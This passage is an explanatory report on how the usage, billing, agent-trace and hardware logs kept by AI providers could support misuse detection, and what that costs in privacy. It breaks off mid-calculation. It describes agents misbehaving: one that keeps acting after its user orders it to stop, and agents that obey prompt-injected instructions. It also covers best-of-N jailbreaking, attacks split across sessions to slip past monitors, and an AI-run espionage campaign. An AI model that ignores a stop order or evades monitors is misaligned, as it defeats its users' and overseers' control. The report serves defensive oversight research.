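# Reusing Billing, Security and Energy Logs for AI Safety Oversight, and the Conflict with Privacy

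## What records an AI service keeps

Companies that sell access to AI models keep records of how people use them in order to charge customers, keep intruders out, repair faults, enforce their own rules and account for electricity. These records are also the obvious place for people who oversee AI systems to start looking for misuse, which is harmful use of a model by a person, and misbehaviour, which is harmful action by an AI system that its user did not ask for. Many of the records contain people's private questions, business documents and working hours, so searching them for signs of harm intrudes on their privacy.

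A log is a stored, time-stamped record of events. Telemetry is the measurements a system automatically sends out about its own operation, such as response times or error counts. The provider is the company that supplies the model, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) or Anthropic (Claude). The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, such as a hospital that offers it to its staff. Content is the prompts and files users send to a model and the responses it returns. Metadata is any other fact about the interaction, such as the account, the time, the model and the number of tokens. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that models process and providers bill for.

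### One request and its records

In an invented example, an engineer at a pump manufacturer opens an AI agent on her laptop at 23:40 on a Sunday. An agent is a program in which a model can take actions, such as opening files or searching the web, as well as answer questions. Her employer pays for it by the token. She connects a folder named "settlement-offer" and asks the agent to compare her manager's proposed exit terms with her contract, then look up the rules on notice.

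Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, saves session transcripts on the user's computer in plain text, for 30 days by default, so that the user can resume a session later. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the program also sends the company telemetry on delays, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths, and users can switch it off.

The request then crosses the network, and the provider logs where it came from. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* lists the IP address (the network address of the connection), browser type, date and time, device identifiers, and a general location inferred from the IP address. OpenAI uses these partly to spot suspicious sign-ins. Another company may also handle the request. For traffic to its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI relies on Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests inside the chosen region.

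Once the request arrives, it produces several records at once. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds for its API, the interface through which customers' own software reaches the models:

- **Abuse-monitoring logs** exist so that OpenAI can enforce its rules on use. They may contain prompts and responses, plus the results of classifiers, which are programs that score text for signs of prohibited use.
- **Application state** is whatever a feature has to store in order to work, such as a conversation thread or an uploaded file.
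- **System data** covers account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. By OpenAI's definition it contains no customer content.

If a customer pays to have content stored in Europe, OpenAI may still process system data elsewhere, because the promise covers only content.

The billing entry is system data and has no field for text. OpenAI's *Usage* documents an interface through which a customer can retrieve token totals, request counts and costs, and break the totals down by model, project, user or API key (the credential that identifies a piece of customer software).

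Saved conversations are application state, kept for the user's convenience. If the engineer had used an ordinary chat window, her exchange would have stayed in her history until she deleted it. OpenAI (in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*) and Anthropic (in *How long do you store my data?*) both commit to removing deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. If a Claude user allows training on their chats, Anthropic may also keep a de-identified copy for up to five years.

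Because she used an agent, there may also be an agent trace, a step-by-step record of what the agent read, decided and did. Traces vary widely in what they contain. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for recording such steps, a trace usually includes the agent's name, a conversation identifier, the model and the token counts, while the text of messages is opt-in. Anthropic offers business customers a much fuller record through its Compliance API, an interface for auditors and security teams. Each session record combines prompts, responses and tool calls with a verified user ID, email address and timestamps, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a product, since withdrawn, whose compliance logs gave employers the conversation but not the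 agent's individual actions. An employer would have the engineer's question and the final answer, but no record of the pages the agent visited.

Who holds many of these records depends on where the customer buys the service. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, or through the version Google manages on its own cloud, the cloud company processes the data instead of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

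The last set of records describes the hardware. The model runs on GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, and monitoring software reads their condition continuously. The default list in *DCGM Exporter Metrics*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, includes clock speeds, temperatures, power draw and total energy consumption. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* adds how much memory is in use. None of these readings identifies a customer. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* advises that operators need signals about health, capacity and GPUs, do not need prompts or responses, and should leave the logging of message text off by default. Meters also measure the electricity that the building and its cooling draw, but the electricity used to answer the engineer's question can't be distinguished there from that of every other job in the hall.

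| Record | Fields | Why it exists | Who holds it | Usual retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing entry | Token totals, request count, model, project, user, API key, cost | To charge for use | Provider, or the cloud company that resells the model; the deployer can view it | OpenAI: as long as accounting, disputes and regulation require; no fixed period |
| Sign-in and network log | IP address, browser, device, date and time, general location | To run the service and protect accounts | Provider; a network company may handle the traffic | OpenAI: as long as service, security or law requires; no fixed period |
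| Abuse-monitoring log | Prompts, responses, classifier results | To enforce rules on use | Provider; on some platforms the cloud company | OpenAI: up to 30 days. Anthropic: 30 days as standard for business customers, longer if flagged |
| Saved conversation | Prompts, responses, files | To let the user return to it | Provider, for the user or deployer | OpenAI and Anthropic: until deletion, then up to 30 days |
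| Agent trace | Steps, tool calls, identifiers, token counts; message text in some versions | To find faults and audit use | Deployer, provider or the user's own machine | OpenAI: stored agent data until deletion. Anthropic: six years by default for local sessions that the Compliance API captures |
| Chip readings | Power, temperature, clock speed, memory use | To keep hardware healthy | Cloud company or data-centre operator | The operator decides |
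| Facility energy reading | Electricity drawn by the building and its cooling over time | To pay for power, plan capacity and report energy use | Data-centre operator | The operator decides |

### How long the text survives

Thirty days is a maximum in most of these policies, so an investigator who arrives on day 20 may find nothing. Anthropic also describes its ordinary practice in two ways. In its developer documentation, it says that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models, which require 30 days of retention. But in *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, it says that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days of receiving or generating them, which implies that it may keep them until then. Perhaps the first statement concerns only what individual features store. Neither customers nor people planning oversight should assume they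 know whether the text still exists.

Different retention periods apply if Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as a violation of its rules. The company then keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven, so a score can count against an account for as much as five years after the text needed to check it is gone. Zero data retention is a contract setting under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after answering. Anthropic still keeps the classifier results for customers with this setting, so there may be no text to check them against from the start. It may also keep text if it needs to comply with the law or combat misuse.

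Some of the text kept longest is stored for customers' audits and legal discovery rather than for the provider's search for misuse. When a company turns on the Compliance API, Anthropic stores transcripts of the agent sessions that employees run on their machines, and keeps them for six years unless the company sets a shorter period. The employer's copy could therefore remain for years after the engineer left her job, even if the copy on her laptop expired after a month. Anthropic keeps the activity feed, a log of who did what and when, for six years regardless of the period the company sets for content.

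### What metadata gives away

By default, current versions of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, export only metadata to the employer, not the text of requests. That metadata always includes members' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect, according to Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for administrators. For the invented request, the export would contain the engineer's email address and the path of a folder named "settlement-offer", and any timestamp would show that she was using it late on a Sunday night. Her manager could work out from this alone that she was studying the offer and had not simply accepted it. Deleting the prompts would give her little protection, because the metadata goes to her employer, the party she has most reason to hide this from.

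*OpenAI's Telemetry*, a newsletter article from Asimov's Addendum, reports usage statistics that its writer computed from their own exported ChatGPT history. Over 30 days, they wrote 495 messages on 29 days, in 105 sessions with a median length of 12 minutes. The export contained full conversations, but figures like these require only the time of each message. When the writer first asked ChatGPT for the numbers, it reported 24 active days instead of 29. A chatbot's account of the data its maker holds is evidently poor evidence of what is in the logs.

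Even billing records can contain clues about content. A sample record in OpenAI's *How to use the Usage API and Cost API* covers about six and a half hours and totals 470 requests, 141,201 input tokens and 9,756 output tokens, or about 300 tokens in and 21 out per request. Long inputs with short outputs look more like software sorting documents than people chatting, but this is only a guess, and the averages could come from a mixture of both.

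Contracts partly determine which records count as content and which as metadata. OpenAI treats a structured output schema, a template a customer writes to set the format of answers, as system data. Anthropic warns healthcare customers to keep patient information out of such templates, because the stored copies lack the protections it gives to prompts. Classifier results are harder to classify. OpenAI describes them as metadata derived from content, but someone who reads a label marking a message as a likely sign of self-harm learns most of what they would have learned from the message itself.

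### Cheap to reuse, collected for something else

Asimov's Addendum argues that regulators should build on what companies already measure, because the data comes live from working systems and companies have already paid to collect it. A company could meet a monitoring duty by giving an auditor secure, limited access to part of its telemetry, without building a new reporting system.

Data protection law restricts how an organisation can keep and reuse logs that contain personal data. Purpose limitation bars it from using personal data collected for one purpose for another, incompatible one. Data minimisation requires it to limit personal data to what the purpose requires, which makes it hard to justify keeping everything in case an investigator wants it someday. Both rules reflect a concern about function creep, the spread of a system or dataset to uses beyond its original purpose, usually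 without a fresh decision on whether those uses are justified.

These objections apply more strongly to some records than to others. An abuse-monitoring log exists only to detect misuse. Sign-in logs are less clear-cut, because OpenAI lists preventing misuse as one purpose of its log and usage data, alongside running the service, research and communicating with users. Whether such a broad list satisfies the law depends on tests of compatibility and necessity. The objections are stronger for a conversation that someone saved to reread, or a trace that an employer switched on to find software faults, because the people in those records accepted them for reasons unrelated to a search for dangerous behaviour.

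Reusing an existing record takes little extra work, but the record may lack what oversight needs, and reusing it may be unfair to people who accepted it for another reason. For example, the billing entry for an engineer's question could show the same token counts as the entry for a request to plan a burglary. Anthropic tells administrators to set up recording before staff get access, because nobody can fill in the missing records later.

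## What detecting misuse requires from records

A provider can usually tell whether a request is harmful from its text, but not from its token count. Some kinds of misuse are visible only when someone reads several conversations together, because each conversation looks ordinary by itself. How much a provider needs to keep depends on the threat it is looking for and how far a case has moved through the detection process.

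### From a score to a ban

Detection starts with a classifier that scores each request as it arrives. The classifier needs the content only while the model is working on it, so the request doesn't have to be stored. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes such a classifier, built for Reflection AI's model Beam. It runs on the model's activations, the internal values the model computes for every token, so a score is available before the answer is complete. In a test on cybersecurity, it caught 93% of harmful passages at a setting that also flagged about 5% of harmless sessions. Running it on one extra GPU cut Beam's output by 0.6%.

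Training the classifier takes far more data than running it. Alfano and colleagues trained theirs on 52,387 conversations, more than half of them from real deployment, and accuracy was still rising at about a million labelled passages. They also found deployment data harder to classify than conversations they had generated artificially. So a monitor that stores nothing may still depend on conversations that someone has stored.

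The next step is to combine scores. Within a single session, the provider needs the messages in order. It often doesn't need to store them, because customers' software commonly resends the whole conversation with each new message. To combine scores across sessions, the provider needs a stored score and time for each request, and an identifier such as an account or API key. Linking different accounts requires more information. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) suggests payment details, device fingerprints, sign-in tokens and IP addresses.

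If the combined score passes a threshold, the system escalates the case to a slower and more expensive check, usually a language model that reads the suspicious passages with some context. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also flags more innocent customers, so setting it means deciding how many of them to disturb.

Investigators need the most information. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes staff reviewing activity to understand what someone was doing and how, and then identifying that person where the evidence allows. They have to distinguish a consultant hired to test a bank's defences from a thief using the same methods, which they cannot do from a score between 0 and 1. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, only a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

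A provider needs only an account's identifier to ban it, but it needs evidence to defend the ban on appeal or to warn a victim. Anthropic also uses its findings to improve its classifiers and shares some findings with governments and other companies. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a different arrangement in which OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer, which still has the text, investigates using its own records.

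### Where each threat first shows

Some threats can be detected from a single message. A request for ready-to-use ransomware is clearly harmful by itself, so a provider can detect and block it without records of earlier requests.

Detecting other threats requires records of the whole session. OpenAI's example is an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. Each action might be acceptable if the user had not given that instruction. In prompt injection, an agent obeys an instruction in an email or web page as if it came from the user. To recognise the resulting payment or file transfer as misuse, a reviewer has to know what the user originally asked for.

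One account can also spread a threat over many sessions. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze of OpenAI gave the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Plenty of system administrators ask about both, so the combination is a reason to look but hardly proof. Repeated variations of a refused prompt are clearer evidence, though any one of them alone is just an odd question. Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards.

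When credentials are stolen, the unusual feature is who is sending the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider's records attribute such activity to the key's legitimate owner, so an investigator who read only the text might blame the victim. The investigator would do better to check the requests against a history of the key's usual network addresses, working hours and volume.

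Some operations can be detected only by comparing many accounts. Anthropic found that one account signed in through the same proxies (servers that hide where a connection comes from) as a group of accounts it had already banned. The account belonged to a reseller passing on requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The sign-in records exposed the reseller, but only the text showed what the customer was working on. Metadata has also been enough to identify who was behind large-scale distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure to trace three campaigns to particular AI companies.

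A longer history of exchanges does not always help detect misuse. A studio in China used Claude to play the invented users of more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas talking to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play product, and neither the deception nor the money-making was visible in any exchange. To detect the fraud, an investigator also had to know what the studio told its customers.

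### The records that exposed an espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation it calls GTG-1002. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets around the world and split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. An AI agent carried out roughly 80 to 90% of the intrusion, according to *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026).

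Anthropic identified the GTG-1002 operation by piecing together evidence from separate agent sessions. The decisive records were therefore the prompts and actions in those sessions, and whatever identifiers linked the sessions. Statistics about the activity would have been much less useful. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a year and counted the attack techniques each had used. GTG-1002 had used 30, about the same as dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk, and several low-risk accounts had used more. GTG-1002 differed because its agent chained the steps together with little human help, which a count of techniques does not capture.

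Anthropic reports that it spent ten days mapping the operation after first noticing it, and banned accounts as it found them. If it had kept no text after each session ended, its investigators could have read only what happened after they noticed the operation.

OpenAI looks for patterns too. BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* covers the company's October 2025 threat report, by which time OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks. The company described its approach as focused on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

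### Experiments with and without history

Researchers have tested how much history adds to misuse detection by giving one monitor a single message or session and another monitor more of the record.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested misuse monitors on single conversations in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They assembled about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. Some contained a harmful task spread over several innocent-looking requests, and others contained a prompt injection. They allowed each monitor to flag up to 10% of the harmless transcripts and measured how many harmful ones it caught.

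Work across separate conversations goes back at least to *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which describes a monitor that follows a user's queries from one conversation to the next, and reports that divided tasks still often got past it. Three experiments from 2026 measure the benefit of such history:

- Isak and Dressman used 336 scenarios, with attacks whose parts came from separate sessions. One detector judged each session alone. Another received the 20 messages most similar to known attack components. Their own design, Magnet, keeps a yes/no list for each user of the harmful components that the user has obtained.
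- Azarafrooz tested 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resembled attacks. The same language model judged one session at a time, then every message at once, then a selection of up to 50 messages. The table gives results for a harder version of the test, in which fewer sessions look harmful on their own.
- Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks, spread over many accounts, in 100 times as much harmless agent traffic. Their monitor groups similar requests from different accounts, and when a group looks suspicious, a language model reads the worst examples together.

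| Experiment | What the monitor receives | Harmful cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues (spread-out tasks) | Current message | 78% | Up to 10% |
| | Conversation so far | 96% | Up to 10% |
| Isak and Dressman | One session | 45% | About 2% |
| | 20 selected messages | 72% | About 4% |
| | Yes/no list for each user | 75% | About 4% |
| Azarafrooz (harder version) | One session | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
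| | All messages | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| | Up to 50 selected messages | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |
| Brown and colleagues | One agent's context | 55% | 1.5% |
| | Related requests across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Isak and Dressman report precision, the share of alerts that are correct, rather than false-alarm rates. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated by assuming that exactly half of their scenarios were harmful, which is consistent with all of their figures.

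History raised detection in every experiment, but adding more of it did not always help. In Azarafrooz's test, the model that read every message caught one attack fewer than the model that read sessions one by one, even though all the messages fit into its input. A selection of 50 messages did better than either. This is encouraging for privacy because the most useful record was a small one, but a system has to examine every message to choose the 50. The test used only 54 scenarios and one family of models, so the exact numbers mean little.

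Detection also depends on what the monitor is asked to judge. In Pramod and colleagues' test, the monitor that caught 96% of spread-out tasks was useless on prompt injections, where its false alarm rate could not be brought below 63%. It judged the intent of the whole conversation, and the harmless transcripts contained the same malicious instructions as the harmful ones, except that the agent had ignored them. A monitor given the same history but asked to judge only the agent's current action caught 94% of the spread-out tasks and 99.7% of the injections.

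On most models, even these action-focused monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of conversations in which the agent declined the harmful request as soon as it had the chance. Pramod and colleagues point out that in a real service this would interrupt people, or send their conversations for human review, when nothing harmful was going to happen.

Brown and colleagues also ran their test with only ten times as much harmless traffic as misuse. The cross-account monitor caught 81 to 87% of campaigns with a false-alarm rate of roughly 2 to 3%, while the ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar rate. Both did worse when the harmless traffic grew tenfold, and real services have far more harmless traffic than that.

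### A hundred thousand false alerts a day

Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day and one in a million is harmful. That makes 100 harmful conversations. A classifier that catches 99% of them raises 99 true alerts. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, which sounds like an excellent result, it raises about 100,000 false ones. Its precision is

99 ÷ (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.1%.

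About one alert in a thousand is real. Now add a second check that uses history to remove 99% of the false alarms and keeps every true one:

99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

Roughly one alert in eleven is now real. If each alert took a reviewer ten minutes, the first system would require about 2,100 people working eight-hour days, and the second about 23. A company could plausibly staff the second system, but its reviewers would still open the conversations of about a thousand innocent customers every day.

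The classifier in this example is better than the ones researchers have built. Alfano and colleagues tested theirs on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and it flagged 0.09% of them at a strict setting and 0.56% at a looser one. The strict setting matches the example's false-alarm rate, but in a separate test on single cybersecurity requests, the classifier at that setting caught only 68% of the harmful ones and flagged 2% of the harmless ones. A classifier also has more chances to raise a false alarm in a long session.

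Tests of a few thousand sessions are too small to show that a monitor is good enough for a service with 100 million conversations a day. Three classifiers that read text flagged none of the 3,217 sessions at the strict setting, but Alfano and colleagues calculate that this result is consistent with a true false-alert rate of up to 0.12%. At that rate, the service would get 120,000 false alerts a day.

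None of the four experiments used history to clear alerts that a first monitor had raised, so they don't establish whether it could remove 99% of false alarms. The closest evidence is from Azarafrooz's experiment, where false alarms fell by 75%, from 12 to 3, when the model got 50 selected messages instead of single sessions. In the worked example, the same reduction would leave about 25,000 false alerts a day, and precision would be 0.4%. In Isak and Dressman's test, the monitor caught many more attacks with history but raised slightly more false alarms.

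Whether a user's history helps a second check correct a false alarm probably depends on who is being flagged. A novelist who asks about poison for one chapter will also have asked about plot and dialogue, which is reassuring. But a security consultant may have spent months asking how to break into computers, and that history may make the second check more likely to flag them. Both checks would then make the same mistake, and the 99% figure could not apply to the people most likely to trigger the first alarm.

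The second check could also discard real cases. If it kept only three quarters of the true alerts, the same share of attacks that Magnet's lists caught, 74 would remain and precision would be about 7%.

The arithmetic is less discouraging when a campaign consists of many conversations, perhaps hundreds, because the provider needs only one good alert to start an investigation that finds the others. Brown and colleagues score their monitor this way, counting a campaign as caught when the monitor blocks any of its harmful requests. But the investigation can find the other conversations only if records of them have been kept.

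### What has to be stored

Anthropic argues that detecting threats such as espionage and data extortion requires temporarily keeping prompts and outputs so that it can analyse them together. Detecting patterns over time does require storing something, because an earlier request can affect the verdict on a later one only if some information that depends on it still exists. If two customers' records are identical, a detector has to treat them identically, even if their past requests were very different.

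That doesn't establish whether the stored record must be text, who must hold it, or for how long. None of the four experiments varied how many days the history covered, so they give no particular reason to prefer Anthropic's 30 days to seven or ninety.

**Scores** are the smallest candidate record. A count of refused requests per account would reveal someone who keeps rephrasing the same prompt, provided the classifier recognises most of the attempts. Isak and Dressman argue that a single running score fails to detect a harmful project split into several parts, because many harmless sessions dilute the score and nobody knows in advance which innocent-looking part will matter once the others arrive. Their argument is persuasive, but they didn't test a running score. The rival that Magnet narrowly beat kept the text of 20 messages instead.

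That makes their result more interesting for privacy than they suggest. Magnet stores no text in its lists. After each session, a language model marks each item on an expert-written list 1 if the answers contained it and 0 if not, and the system merges these marks with the user's earlier ones. For a phishing kit, the list might consist of a login form that captures passwords, a deceptive email and hosting instructions. Three sessions that each supplied one item would be marked 100, 010 and 001. These merge into 111, which means the user has every part of the kit. The system raises an alert when a user has a large enough share of any attack's components. By the same reconstruction as in the table, this caught 126 of 168 attacks, compared with 121 for the 20 messages of text.

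The lists cover only attacks that an expert has already broken down into parts, and if the expert adds an attack later, nobody can check for it in old sessions whose text is gone. The marks also never disappear, so an honest web developer will eventually have marks for building a login form, writing an email template and asking about hosting. A company whose employees share one account would accumulate all three marks much sooner. Letting old marks expire would help, but the lists would then miss slow campaigns.

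**Embeddings** are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that similar texts have similar numbers. A provider can use them to discover that 40 accounts are asking for nearly the same thing, without knowing in advance what to look for. Brown and colleagues use embeddings to group requests but don't rely on them to judge misuse. Their system also keeps the text of suspicious requests for a language model to read. Embeddings are not anonymous either. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues showed that they could often reconstruct short texts word for word from their embeddings, so a provider that deletes prompts but keeps the embeddings may still hold most of the information in them.

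**Summaries** are easier for people to use, and Anthropic has tried them at scale. In *Clio* (2024), Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described a system for studying how people use Claude without analysts reading their chats. A model summarised each conversation, leaving out personal details as instructed. The system grouped similar summaries, discarded groups that came from too few accounts, and had a model write a title and description for each remaining group. Analysts saw only the descriptions. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken Anthropic's rules.

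Clio was built to find what many people were doing, and its privacy rule, which discards small groups, would also discard a lone attacker. It reduced how many people read the original conversations, but it needed them as input, so they still had to be stored for a while. It also grouped conversations in batches. Brown and colleagues consider this kind of repeated regrouping too slow for live traffic because the work grows with the square of the number of stored transcripts. Their monitor compares each new request only with the centre of each existing group, which adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

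Anthropic has continued to work from summaries. Guru and colleagues wrote one for each of their 832 banned accounts and extracted the attack techniques from those. But in the GTG-1002 case, the most important feature had no category in their scheme, which they could notice because investigators had already studied the case in detail. A summary covers what its designers thought to ask about, and new kinds of misuse tend to raise other questions. Anthropic, which built Clio, still insists on keeping the text for its most capable models, so it evidently doesn't think summaries are enough.

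Detection can start with even less data. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) describes a two-stage method for online platforms in general. The system first looks for unusual patterns in total counts, with no account identifiers. It opens the participation logs only after that, to find accounts that repeatedly turn up when the counts are distorted. An AI provider could look for large reseller networks this way without reading any prompts. But a careful espionage group with a few accounts would barely change the totals, so the method could miss it.

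Raw text is hardest to replace at the end of the process. Smaller records can often raise an alert, but the consultant and the thief may have the same scores, lists and embeddings. A provider could therefore keep small records for everyone and text only for accounts that have already raised suspicion. It would then usually lack the text from the beginning of a campaign, before anything looked suspicious.

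### The least data for each threat

In the table, "least data" means enough to justify a closer look. Confirming the suspicion usually takes more, and the last column lists what.

| Threat | Where it first shows | Least data that reveals it | What confirming it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | One request | The text, while the model processes it | The same text, if the user appeals |
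| Prompt injection | One session | The user's task and the agent's actions | The email, page or file with the instruction |
| Agent that ignores an order to stop | One session | The order and the actions after it | The full agent trace |
| Repeated variations of a refused prompt | Many requests from one account | A count of refusals, or embeddings that show near-copies | A few of the prompts |
| Harmful project in several parts | Many sessions | A yes/no list of known components | The text of the relevant sessions |
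| Stolen credentials | One account's history | Usual IP addresses, hours and volume for each key | Contact with the key's owner |
| Reseller or distillation network | Many accounts | Sign-in records, IP addresses and request volumes | Some text, to learn what the network is for |
| Espionage or extortion campaign | Many sessions, often many accounts | Scores and embeddings that link related sessions | Prompts and agent actions from before the first alert |
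| Fraud that looks like an ordinary product | Outside the conversations | Linked accounts, plus what the operator tells its customers | Evidence from app stores, victims or other companies |

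## Billing, hardware and energy records

A company that rents out computer chips usually has no permission to look at what its customers run on them, but it can learn about their work from records that contain no prompts or responses. Billing records show who rented chips, how many and for how many hours, which is enough to estimate how much computing each customer did. Readings of power and memory use can often show whether a job was training, in which a developer adjusts a model using large amounts of data, or inference, in which a finished model answers requests.

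Such records are useful to regulators mainly because some safety rules depend on how much computation is used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), and its developer must notify the European Commission. A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Checking such a report, or noticing that one is missing, does not require reading users' conversations.

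### Cloud companies as record keepers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the companies that supply computing power act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks do between their customers and the authorities that look for money laundering. These companies would secure the systems, keep records, verify what customers declare, and enforce rules by cutting off access.

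Keeping records takes little new effort, because the cloud company already collects most of the information needed about who used its chips and how much. It stores this information and makes it available to the authorities when the law requires. Verifying what a customer has declared takes more effort, because someone has to compare the declaration with the records. For example, a developer might claim to have trained several small models when it trained one large model that it should have reported.

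Heim and colleagues based their account of the available data on interviews with six cloud companies and on published privacy policies:

| Data | What it helps to establish | Do cloud companies collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Who the customer is | Yes | Much of it, yes |
| Chips requested and hours used | How much computing, and of what likely kind | Yes, for billing | Hardly, if at all |
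| Power draw and network traffic of a group of machines | How much computing, and of what kind | Yes, for maintenance | By altering the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of individual chips and their memory | How much computing, and of what kind | Some do | By altering the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | What exactly the job did | No | Not applicable |

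The weakest data is about identity. A front company with a real bank account can rent chips, and the billing record will correctly name the company but not who controls it. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from finance, which can go as far as commissioning an intelligence report on who ultimately owns a customer. That would be excessive for someone renting a single chip, but very few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model.

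Their verification procedure uses the same filter. The cloud company first lists the hardware combinations that could efficiently train such a model and collects examples of how different jobs look on them. When a customer requests one of those combinations, the company checks their identity, asks what they plan to do, compares the answer with the readings, and investigates if the two don't match. It ignores all other customers. Since most customers never come near the threshold, this protects privacy much better than the misuse monitors that score every message.

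Cloud companies can't tell from these records which data a developer trained on, or whether it ran a promised safety test. To check, they would need the developer's code or data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which a sealed part of the chip confirms one fact about a job without revealing anything else, will eventually help. As of 2024, nobody had fully tested it for this purpose in commercial data centres.

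The proposal has two limits for oversight of AI use. First, it covers companies that rent out chips, not those that sell access to finished models, so it wouldn't have exposed someone who asks a chatbot for ransomware. Second, some of the largest AI developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply to a company's internal use, but records a company keeps on itself are a much weaker check than records it keeps on a customer.

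### US rules on identifying the customer

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or hold accounts (Department of Commerce, 2024). The companies' foreign resellers would have had to do the same, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. The proposal would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models.

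AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the measure as proposed but not enacted, using a copy from March 2025. No final rule appears to have followed. The proposal rested on two executive orders, and the one on AI lapsed in January 2025. Critics had already complained, according to Heim and colleagues, that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and make US cloud companies less competitive. Heim and colleagues would instead check only customers at the frontier of AI, but would include Americans.

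The identity checks that US rules now require come from export control and concern who owns a company. For years, the United States restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but not their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in a third country even if it would have needed a licence to import them.

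The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closes much of that gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent company in, China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommender systems, such as the ones online shops use, are exempt.

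To comply, a data centre has to combine its records of who the customer is and how much computing it gets, the two records that Heim and colleagues wanted it to keep. But the rule has a different purpose and depends on where a company's parent has its headquarters, so a dangerous project run by a company in a friendly country would pass.

Congress has considered going further. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would give the Bureau power to license remote access itself, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Cloud Security Act, a bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Department of Commerce suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Cloud companies generally may not disclose customers' content or records to the government,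 according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), so a company takes a legal risk if it reports something suspicious in its own billing data. In the same announcement, co-sponsor John Moolenaar described the bill as requiring companies to verify their users' identities, a much stronger measure than the voluntary reporting the announcement sets out.

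### How much computing a customer used

The basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the job actually achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. NVIDIA's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of them for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, and achieves 40% utilisation:

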